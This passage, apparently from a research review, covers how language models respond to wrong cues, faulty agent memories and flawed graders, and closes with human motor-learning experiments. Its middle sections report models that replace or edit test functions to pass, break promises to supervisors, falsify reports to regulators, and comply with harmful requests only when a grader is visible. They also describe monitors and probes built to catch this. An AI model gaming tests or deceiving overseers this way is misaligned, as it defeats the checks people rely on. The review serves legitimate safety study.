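Clipping may explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could push a model in a consistent direction. Many training methods use it to limit how far one update can change a word's probability. Suppose increases stop at 1.2 times the old probability and decreases at 0.8 times. A word with a probability of 0.05 can then rise only to 0.06. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never stops its increases. It does limit the decreases of both words. Random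 pushes therefore tend to make likely words more likely, and a model whose usual approach is good may then use it more reliably. For Qwen2.5-Math, that approach is thought to be reasoning in the form of program code.

Clipping is probably not the whole explanation. In Rad and colleagues' theory, its effect vanishes when updates are small. Gupta and Joshi describe later work that found the bias from clipping too small to act as a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

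### Prior ability or leaked test questions

Qwen may have done well on MATH-500 because it had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that rewards unrelated to good reasoning lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorized answers. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest held too recently for the model to have memorized its questions. But AIME is also much harder than MATH-500, so a method that only brings out existing ability might fail there even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500.

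Leaked questions can't easily explain the results on Operation. In the same completion test, neither of Wu and colleagues' models reproduced any Operation question exactly, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help when the model can already solve a task, which they measure by whether at least one of several attempts is right. Accuracy on a single attempt would be a poor guide, since Qwen started with a higher score on BBH than on Operation, but random rewards lowered its BBH score.

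*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the clearest evidence for prior ability. In one experiment, each training prompt consisted of an instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens instead of a question. Coin tosses decided the rewards. A version of OLMo-2 still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out test questions, though the gain depended on keeping the instruction. Since neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any information about how to solve a problem, the training must have brought out something the model could already do. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it is not limited to Qwen.

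Prior ability therefore explains more of the evidence than leaked questions do. But the two explanations are compatible, because a model can already produce an answer it has memorized. Leaks probably inflated Qwen's gains on MATH-500 in particular. Random rewards also do little for some Qwen models. When Rad and colleagues' verifier was no better than chance (J = 0), Qwen2.5-3B improved by only 0.6 points on Python problems.

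### Has noise worked as a treatment?

None of these studies shows that noise in labels or rewards works as a remedy. In every direct comparison, clean labels or correct rewards did about as well as corrupted ones, or better. Tests with noise showed that other changes reduced dependence on a faulty signal: more varied starting conditions in the 2018 study, methods that limit memorization in Schonfeld and Wisnia's networks, and better preparation in Rahman and colleagues' Llama model.

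The gains from random rewards don't show that noise works as a remedy either. They show that a model improved on its starting point, not that it would rely less on a cue or a grader than a model trained with correct rewards.

To test whether noise helps, researchers would need to train two copies of a model with the same biased verifier, randomly flipping some of the verifier's verdicts for one copy. They would then grade both copies against the correct answers and count how often each exploited the verifier's bias. They would need to compare the copies at equal accuracy because noise slows learning. After the same number of steps, the noisy copy might exploit the bias less only because it had learned less overall.

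## Observations of agents misled by their own memory

Many language-model agents read a record of their own past work before each new task. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The agent finishes a task, and its software stores the task with the solution or with a lesson drawn from it.
2. When a new task arrives, the software measures how closely its description resembles those of the stored tasks.
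3. The software copies the closest records into the agent's prompt.
4. The agent acts, and the result may become a new record.

The model's weights don't change in this loop, so a record can affect the agent only as a cue. The record may be right, out of date or wrong, and the prompt usually doesn't show which. An agent fails the wrong-cue test of independent evaluation if it can solve a task without a record but not when shown a misleading one.

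### Agents repeat what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. The more a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with it. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience following".

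The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. A better test used the same retrieved driving records but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent immediately did better than it had with its own paths, and the gap grew over time for an agent that normally stored everything it did. Errors in old paths had therefore been passing into new ones, which were then stored as records.

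The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four storage rules.

| New records stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those the answer key confirmed | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than keeping only the 100 to 180 original records. The last row stands in for a careful human reviewer, which few working agents have.

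*STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100, the lowest possible score in ScienceWorld, on a task that an agent without memory solved.

### A correct memory for a different question

A record can mislead an agent even if it was accurate when stored. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the stored question states that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain and asks which country his club is in. The stored answer is France. A new question states that Messi now plays for Inter Miami and asks the same thing. With the old record in its context, the model still answers France.

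Tang and colleagues tested two models with four memory systems on questions about changed facts, logic, and cause and effect. Every stored answer was right for its original question. The old answer still applied to some new questions, but didn't fit others that had much of the same wording. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.8-27B with one of the systems, Mem0.

| Questions | Old answer applies: no memory → memory | Old answer doesn't apply: no memory → memory |
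|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | 68.0% → 85.3% | 71.3% → 62.6% |
| Logic | 85.4% → 93.1% | 86.1% → 80.0% |
| Cause and effect | 60.1% → 79.6% | 61.2% → 46.6% |

On the changed facts, adding the memory turned 11.6% of all answers from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. The model got 71.3% right without memory, so about one in six of its right answers became wrong. Some answers would change on any second attempt, but about as many in each direction, so most of the difference comes from the memory.

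To test how overlap between old and new questions changed the effect of memory, Tang and colleagues split each record into separate pieces of evidence and varied how many of them the new question repeated. Memory had little effect when the new question repeated few pieces, lowered accuracy most when it repeated an intermediate number, and helped when it repeated nearly all of them.

Simple assumptions produce the same curve. Let s be the overlap, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model adopts the stored answer with probability s, the stored answer is right with probability s², and the model is right 70% of the time on its own. Memory then changes accuracy by s(s² − 0.7):

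| Overlap | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | 0 | −15.9 | −22.5 | −10.3 | +30.0 |

The recovery at high overlap follows from the experiment's design, because the stored answer becomes right again as the evidence matches. The low-overlap result is more informative. The stored answer was usually wrong but did little damage, so the models were already discounting records that looked irrelevant. They had trouble with records that looked relevant but differed in one decisive detail.

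They could often notice that detail when prompted to. An instruction to put the current question ahead of retrieved text raised Qwen's score on the changed facts from 62.6% to 72.6%, slightly above its score without memory. Qwen still benefited from memory where the old answer applied. The model could therefore still judge the question, but often didn't without the instruction.

Tang and colleagues propose a more elaborate remedy, MemTrim, which removes stored facts that conflict with the new question and discards the old answer if any fact supporting it has changed. When the old answer didn't apply, MemTrim scored 1.1 points higher than the plain instruction on logic questions and 2.2 points higher on cause-and-effect questions.

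### Which failures come from memory

An agent with a memory in its prompt can also fail for reasons unrelated to the memory. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with five kinds of memory, on tasks ranging from household chores to customer service. Without memory, the same agent had solved each of these tasks in all three attempts. A second language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and judged the cause.

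| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item | 70 |
| It applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 |
| It misread or misused a sound item | 45 |
| It followed a sound item but missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

The first four rows make up 52% of the failures. In one case, the task was to look at a vase under a desk lamp. The agent must be holding the object to complete this task, but its memory contained a rule that the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was beside it. The run behind the rule had continued for several turns with a pencil lying beside the lit lamp, and ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. The new agent followed the rule, left the vase on the desk and declared the task done.

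Many of the other 48% are probably bad luck. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task succeeds three times in a row 73% of the time, and then has a 10% chance of failing on the fourth attempt. When Lee and colleagues checked this by running the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier attempts. Existing memory systems had similar or higher failure rates on these tasks.

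The paper's own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. With WikiTrace, the agent failed 4.5% of the time on tasks it could already do, so the system prevented more failures than it caused even on those tasks. An agent with the same lessons but no links failed 6.5% of the time. Wrong or out-of-scope items accounted for 26 failures without the links and 13 with them. Average scores across all tasks were 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with links.

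Some of the gain probably came from the WikiTrace prompt rather than the links. The prompt also told the agent to check a lesson that lacked detail, came from a failed run or conflicted with another. In three of the test environments, Lee and colleagues looked separately at runs in which the agent never opened a source. It still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone, and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. This fits Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which a plain instruction succeeded.

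### Lessons that get worse with each update

In some memory systems, the agent keeps revising a set of general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this approach on puzzles from ARC-AGI, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles with 100% accuracy. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly and updated its lessons after each one, with the correct solution available. With the resulting lessons in its prompt, its accuracy on them fell to 54%. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body and graph show that it is the accuracy.

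When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it kept its perfect score, so correct solutions could produce harmless lessons. But choosing puzzles that a model has just solved tends to inflate its starting score. A repeat with ten runs on 33 puzzles gives a better estimate of the effect. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten.

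Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so longer prompts do not explain the loss. The content of the lessons matters more. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the project, reproduces some of them. One lesson began as a usable hint about the largest object in the grid. After 50 rounds of rewriting, it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying which one. Another recommended a lighter or an oven for changing the state of a substance, which does not work when the task is to freeze something.

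To find out which part of the update did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change:

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but did not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

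Banning rewriting and deleting recovered only 6.8 points, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step. Hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20. The old lessons therefore seem to act as a misleading cue both when the model solves puzzles and when it writes new lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer version of this cycle, in which a faulty lesson shapes the agent's actions and those actions become the evidence for the next lesson. It proposes keeping the records of what happened and writing new guidance for each task.

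More capable agents also decline, but they don't always end up worse than they were without memory. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control of its own memory for 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy was 40% without memory, and with memory it peaked at 58% and ended at 48%.

Agents with memory do not always decline. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks and saw no collapse in three memory designs that limited the memory's size. A fourth design put every record into every prompt. Its success rate fell to zero when the records exceeded the model's 272,000-token input limit, because the prompt was rejected, not because the records were misleading. That agent had succeeded only 4%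 to 8% of the time before then, so a gradual decline would have been hard to detect.

### Memory reward inflation

Outside benchmarks, an agent often has no answer key and has to grade its own work. It stores the grade with the solution and later takes a high grade as a reason to trust that solution. If the grading is too generous, wrong solutions become trusted examples. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports generous grading in three models that answered factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

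Having another model check the grades did little to correct them, because it tended to misjudge the same answers. In Haiku's memory, the correlation between stored grades and correctness was 0.22. Corrections based on GPT-5.4's judgment raised it to 0.32, while corrections from a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that inflated grades compound. Suppose a share p of trusted records is wrong, and the agent's error rate is e = 0.32 + 0.38p. The agent approves 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. The share of newly trusted records that are wrong is then

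0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

With p = 0, the formula gives 28%. Putting 28% back in gives 39%, repeating the step gives 43%, and the sequence settles at 45%. The researchers estimated these numbers from an agent that wrote database queries, and 42% of its trusted records were wrong. They take the close match between 45% and 42% as evidence of compounding.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the formula gives the same result whatever caused the errors. The agent's overall error rate was about 46%, and the formula gives 42% for e = 0.46. An otherwise identical agent with no memory had an error rate of 47.6%, for which the formula gives 43%, so the same grader would have approved about as many wrong answers without a feedback loop.

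The agent's error rate was 61% when all of its retrieved records were wrong and 32% when none were. This pattern held for easy, moderate and hard questions. But similar questions can be difficult for the same reason, such as a confusing database, so a wrong record may predict a new error without causing it.

Lowering the inflated grades is a more direct test. Asadolahi and colleagues did this with LUCID, which looks for signs of error that can be detected without the correct answer:

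- The query crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, although the question expects an answer.
- It searches for a name or value that is not in the question, which may have come from an old record.

LUCID lowers the grade of a flagged record without changing its content. About 90% of flagged records were wrong, compared with about 46% of all records. If demoting a wrong record has benefit g and demoting a right one has harm h, the average effect of a demotion is 0.9g − 0.1h, so the method helps unless h is more than nine times g. LUCID misses many errors, but those records keep their existing grades.

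Memory helped the agent slightly even when its own grades were inflated. On 1,534 database questions, the agent scored 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with memory that used its own grades, and 56.9% with LUCID. These scores are averages over two task orders, in which LUCID improved on the agent's own grades by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

### From following a memory to depending on it

The models in these experiments were not trained with the memories they later read, so the results do not show that training with a reliable memory made them follow it. The habit may come from general training, in which the text in a prompt is usually relevant. The earlier experiments did use agents trained with a memory, but tested what happened when the memory was missing, not when it was wrong.

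To connect the two, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same tasks with the same reward. The first copy would always have an accurate record in its prompt, the second would have none, and the third would have a plausible but wrong record on a fifth of its tasks. They would then test the starting model and all three copies on new tasks with an accurate record, no record, neutral text of the same length, and a partly overlapping record with a wrong answer.

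The main measurement would use tasks that every version reliably solves without help. For each version, the researchers would subtract the failure rate when they reran the task without a wrong record from the failure rate with one. If this difference rose more in the first copy than in the second, training with a reliable memory would have made the model more likely to follow a bad one, as the two-weight calculation predicts. A smaller rise in the third copy would be evidence that noise helps. If wrong records spoiled 16% of answers for one copy and 26% for another, about 260 such tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

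## Evidence that language models adapt to their grader

A misleading memory affects an agent only through its prompt, but training with a flawed grader changes the model's weights, so the model can learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of doing the task well.

Suppose that an answer of L hundred words has a usefulness of 6L − L², which peaks at 300 words. A reward model that learns only from answers of 100 and 200 words can fit them exactly with the score 2 + 3L. Training a policy on that score then makes its answers longer and longer:

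| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Usefulness | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Score and usefulness rise together up to 300 words. After that, the score keeps rising while usefulness falls, which researchers call reward-model over-optimization. Random noise in the score would not help, because it leaves the average slope at 3. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained others to imitate it. As they optimized harder against one of these imitations, its score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose and then fell.

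### What reward models pick up from their data

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which pairs such a model can judge from general rules and which it has to memorize. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair in 20 of them. If the model favors the right answer with a probability of 0.9 after training on a pair and 0.4 without it, the pair's memorization score is the difference, 0.5.

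On two datasets, the models had learned that longer and more compliant answers are better. They applied this rule to new pairs of answers even where it was wrong, and had to memorize exceptions, such as when people preferred a short answer or a refusal. A policy could raise its score by exploiting the rule, but Verhoeven and colleagues did not train policies to test this.

The reward models also used cues from how researchers had collected the data. In the PRISM dataset, 21 language models had written the answers, and which model wrote an answer was among the strongest predictors of memorization. The reward models never saw those models' names, so they must have used differences in style. They did worse when both answers came from the same language model, as they might if a cue had been removed. But PRISM compares different language models only at the start of a conversation, and two later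 answers from the same one may be harder to tell apart.

The models also memorized easy pairs, in which people had a strong preference, more than difficult ones. The training objective for PRISM uses the strength of the preference, which may explain part of this pattern, but the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where the objective doesn't use it. All these results are correlations, and the memorization scores for individual pairs are noisy because only five models were trained without each pair.

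### Separating the grader from the task

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to satisfy the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on those beliefs. This definition covers both models that value reward for its own sake and models that pursue it for another purpose, so the study does not settle the dispute over Turner's claim.

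The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize it as a test.

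The documents need to say that the grader and users disagree in order to test whose preferences influence the model more. Suppose believing that the grader prefers double quotes adds g to the log-odds that the model uses them, and believing the opposite subtracts g. Let u be the same quantity for users. If the documents mention only the grader, the model may infer that users agree, and the two copies' log-odds then differ by 2(g + u). A model that cares only about users (g = 0) would then seem to be serving the grader. If the documents say that the grader and users disagree, the difference is 2(g − u), which is positive only when the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' does.

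In preliminary tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that EU law required it, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law.

Because the measure is relative, it could also rise if users had less influence on the model. The researchers therefore paired the grader with three other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) and paired those three with each other. With six pairings, three features of coding style and two directions, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each version of the model they tested.

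The method was first checked on models trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

### Later versions sided more with the grader

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the three other authorities grew between the earliest and latest versions, while the differences among those three changed comparatively little. The simpler explanation is that the grader gained influence, since the alternative requires all three of the others to have lost about the same amount. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

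Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
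| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so it did not learn this from the documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. In effect, this is a wrong-cue test in which the cue is a belief about the grader, and the late version followed the cue. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

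Someone reading the models' reasoning would probably have missed much of this change, because both versions reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on the researchers' targeted tests.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the trend arises because later versions absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so remember the documents more often. Neither explanation was sufficient, and the small changes in the pairings without the grader also count against both. However, the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

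*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not reproduce the effect. This could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that the method did not work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

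Some independent support comes from two models, supplied by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one coding style choice, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86. The original Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points and its cheating version by 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

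A visible grader can also act as a cue. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests elsewhere, as the ordinary version did. It complied with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. The model seems to have learned separate rules for graded and ungraded situations, as can happen with cue dropout.

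Models with a strong tendency to reason about tests and graders can behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that such models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

### Why varied tasks may not help

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a reason to expect that more varied tasks would make a language model more likely to fit its grader. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. In the 2018 experiment with corrupted rewards, by contrast, agents learned the true reward when they trained on 100 random seeds but not when they trained on only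 one.

A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), tracks traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For small training steps and a trait that a share p of attempts have, the equation gives

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If 10% of attempts involve thinking about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Once half of the attempts have this trait, the right-hand side is 0.025, so the trait spreads nearly three times as fast. A trait can spread even if the reward does not refer to it. In the paper's simulations, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, and traits that correlated with quality spread.

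Training in varied environments can favor a strategy that works in all of them over tricks that each work in only one. In a simple example, each unit of training in an environment raises the log-weight of the local trick by 1 and that of the general strategy by 0.5. The general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than each trick, so its log-weight starts at −6.9 if the tricks start at 0. After 20 units in one environment, the trick is at 20 and the general strategy is at 10 − 6.9 = 3.1. If the same 20 units are spread evenly over ten environments, the general strategy still reaches 3.1, but each trick gets only two units and reaches 2.

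*Physics of RL*, which also uses a toy model, finds that a rarer tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough. But varied training also favors general skills such as arithmetic and careful reading, because they too work in many environments. Redwood Research similarly argues that what a model learns depends on both which patterns training selects and how likely each pattern was to begin with.

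The 2018 result doesn't contradict this prediction, because the seeds in that study shared only the true reward. When one grader marks many different tasks, the tasks share that grader's preferences. In the thermometer example, adding more patients would not teach the model to use the thermometer if every patient's file were exact.

Trainers can teach a model to discount a hint by replacing it with a wrong one, but this is also harder to do with a grader. They can correct a model that follows a wrong hint because the reward doesn't come from the hint. But the reward does come from the grader, and as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict gets full marks every time. Trainers could include false claims about the grading in some prompts and then mark by the intended standard. This would penalize a model for relying on those claims, but not for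 working out how the grader actually marks.

### Catching a model that rewrites its tests

A small benchmark of remedies shows that a model can quickly learn to exploit its grader. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on medium and hard programming problems. The grading software called a function named run_tests(), which the model could replace by defining its own version. The prompt mentioned the function but didn't say that the model could replace it.

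Before training, Qwen exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of cases. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, about 79% of its programs passed only the tests it had written. Another 14% were correct, but Qwen had still replaced the tests. Training without the loophole left the rate of exploitation near zero.

The researchers then added a monitor to flag cheating, and either penalized the flagged attempts or screened them out of training. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0% under the penalty but reached 0.9% under screening. Screening left in correct programs that also replaced the tests, and the habit of replacing tests spread with them, which is the kind of hitchhiking the Price equation describes.

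The monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented cheating. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it kept cheating at 0%. With an artificially weakened monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating averaged 15%, because cheating took over in one run. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time, but penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, probably because it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Its many false alarms made Qwen learn less about programming.

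In the runs where cheating took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. Qwen may have been adapting to the monitor as well as to the tests, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

### Inoculation prompting

The same researchers tried inoculation prompting, a remedy that deliberately uses cue dependence. Trainers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior or describes it as acceptable, then remove the instruction after training. They hope the model will learn to cheat only when asked.

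A simple calculation shows how this could work if the log-odds of cheating are b + w when the instruction is present and b when it is absent. The instruction is present in every training example, so b and w receive the same gradient and each accounts for half of any increase. Qwen's cheating rate rose from 0.09% to 79%, which is a rise in log-odds from −7.0 to 1.3.

| Instruction during training | Cheating at the start, with it | Cheating at the end, with it | Cheating at the end, without it |
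|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79% |
| Has no effect at the start | 0.09% | 79% | 5.5% |
| Makes cheating common at the start | 25% | 79% | 0.3% |

In the last row, the instruction already makes the untrained model likely to cheat, so training raises the log-odds of cheating by only 2.4 and b by only 1.2. This small rise in b is a good reason to choose an instruction that makes the untrained model cheat, as the researchers did. But the reward is the same however the increase is divided between b and w. If most of it goes into b in a real network, the model will also cheat without the instruction.

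In some runs, Qwen rarely cheated once the instruction was removed, but in others it had learned to cheat almost completely. The instruction that protected best against this also reduced programming performance the most. Adding training examples without the instruction would help only if their tests had no loophole, since cheating would otherwise earn a reward there too.

Inoculation had worked better in earlier studies, but these had other aims or used other kinds of training. In one, it reduced cheating in a model that learned by copying examples, and in another, at Anthropic, it stopped a larger model's cheating from leading to wider misbehavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites inoculation as one reason that motives such as reward-seeking are far from certain to arise. Højmark and colleagues regard it as a partial remedy, and cite later work in which models still misbehaved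 after common interventions, but only when the context contained certain triggers. The calculation suggests the same weakness, because a prompt that resembles the old instruction could bring the cheating back.

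## Behavioural experiments with people and animals

Inoculation prompting works only if a model behaves differently once a familiar instruction is removed. Coaches and teachers, by contrast, usually want a learner to do as well alone as with help. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this by letting them practice with feedback and then taking it away.

In research on how people learn movements (motor learning), the usual feedback is "knowledge of results", such as telling someone after each attempt that the movement took 40 milliseconds too long. This feedback is a cue for the next attempt, and more of it generally improves performance during practice. The guidance hypothesis, from a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter, holds that people who get feedback after every attempt come to rely on it and do worse when it stops. One proposed reason is that they never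 learn to evaluate their attempts independently by detecting their own errors.

### Early evidence for the guidance hypothesis

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) explain in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* that the 1984 review found only a few experiments that tested people without feedback after practice. In two of them, people who received feedback on 10% of attempts did better in the later test than people who received it on every attempt. But everyone in these experiments received feedback ten times, so the 10% group made 100 attempts and the 100% group made only ten, and the extra practice could explain the whole result.

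Schmidt and Shapiro therefore kept the amount of practice equal across groups. Students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 550 milliseconds. One group of 16 received feedback on all 102 attempts and another on every third attempt. The second group improved more slowly during practice. In tests without feedback ten minutes and two days later, the groups did not differ significantly, although their report's summary says that less frequent feedback led to better retention.

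A second experiment, with 72 students and a target of one second, had a clearer result. Each student saw a graph of their times after every attempt, or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average time was off target by 22 milliseconds in the first group and 52 in the last. Two days later, without feedback, the order had reversed, with errors of about 51 milliseconds for feedback after every attempt and 26 for feedback after every 15. (One sentence in the report swaps these two figures, but the rest of the text makes the direction clear.)

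The guidance hypothesis does not easily explain the timing of this reversal. A learner who depends on feedback should get worse as soon as it stops, but the groups were about equal after ten minutes. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that waiting for feedback may have made the students less likely to forget what they had learned. They also suggest that it made students pay attention to their own movements, which fits the longest-wait group's improvement during the final test.

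A better-known study, by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), compared feedback on 50% and 100% of attempts. According to Reid and Bolton Swafford (2020), in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats*, the 50% group did worse in practice but better in the later test. However, a review by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) lists Winstein and Schmidt's first experiment among those that did not confirm this reversal. They conclude that the reversal is not a general effect and appears only with certain laboratory tasks and extensive practice. They read the evidence as showing mainly that teachers don't need to give feedback after every attempt.

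### Later tests and failed replications

The largest analysis of these experiments, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021), combined 75 comparisons from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. It found that reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect during practice, soon afterward or after a delay.

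The experiments were too small to detect a modest effect, so this doesn't show that the effect is zero. An earlier version of the analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimated the benefit of less frequent feedback at 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and 0.21 after a delay. The two estimates did not differ significantly. The 37 studies behind them averaged 31 participants. If the true benefit is 0.21 standard deviations, an experiment with two groups of 15 has only about a 9% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 360 people in each group.

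Individual experiments also disagree. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* is a study of golf putting. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) reports the opposite of the guidance effect in an experiment with a ski simulator. Frequent feedback may help with complex movements because beginners can't yet work out what they are doing wrong, much as hints help a model with questions it never gets right.

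Some results of Reid and Bolton Swafford's own experiment are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis it is meant to support. They trained 26 rats to press a left lever and then a right one. Lights and tones marked sequences as right or wrong on 0%, 67% or 100% of trials, depending on the group. When these signals stopped, the 67% group was the most accurate. But that group had also been more accurate than the 100% group during training, so it may have learned the task better. A rat that depends on the signals should do well with them and get worse without them. The 100% group was not significantly worse than the group that never had signals, so the experiment gives little evidence that constant feedback did harm.

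### Feedback during the movement

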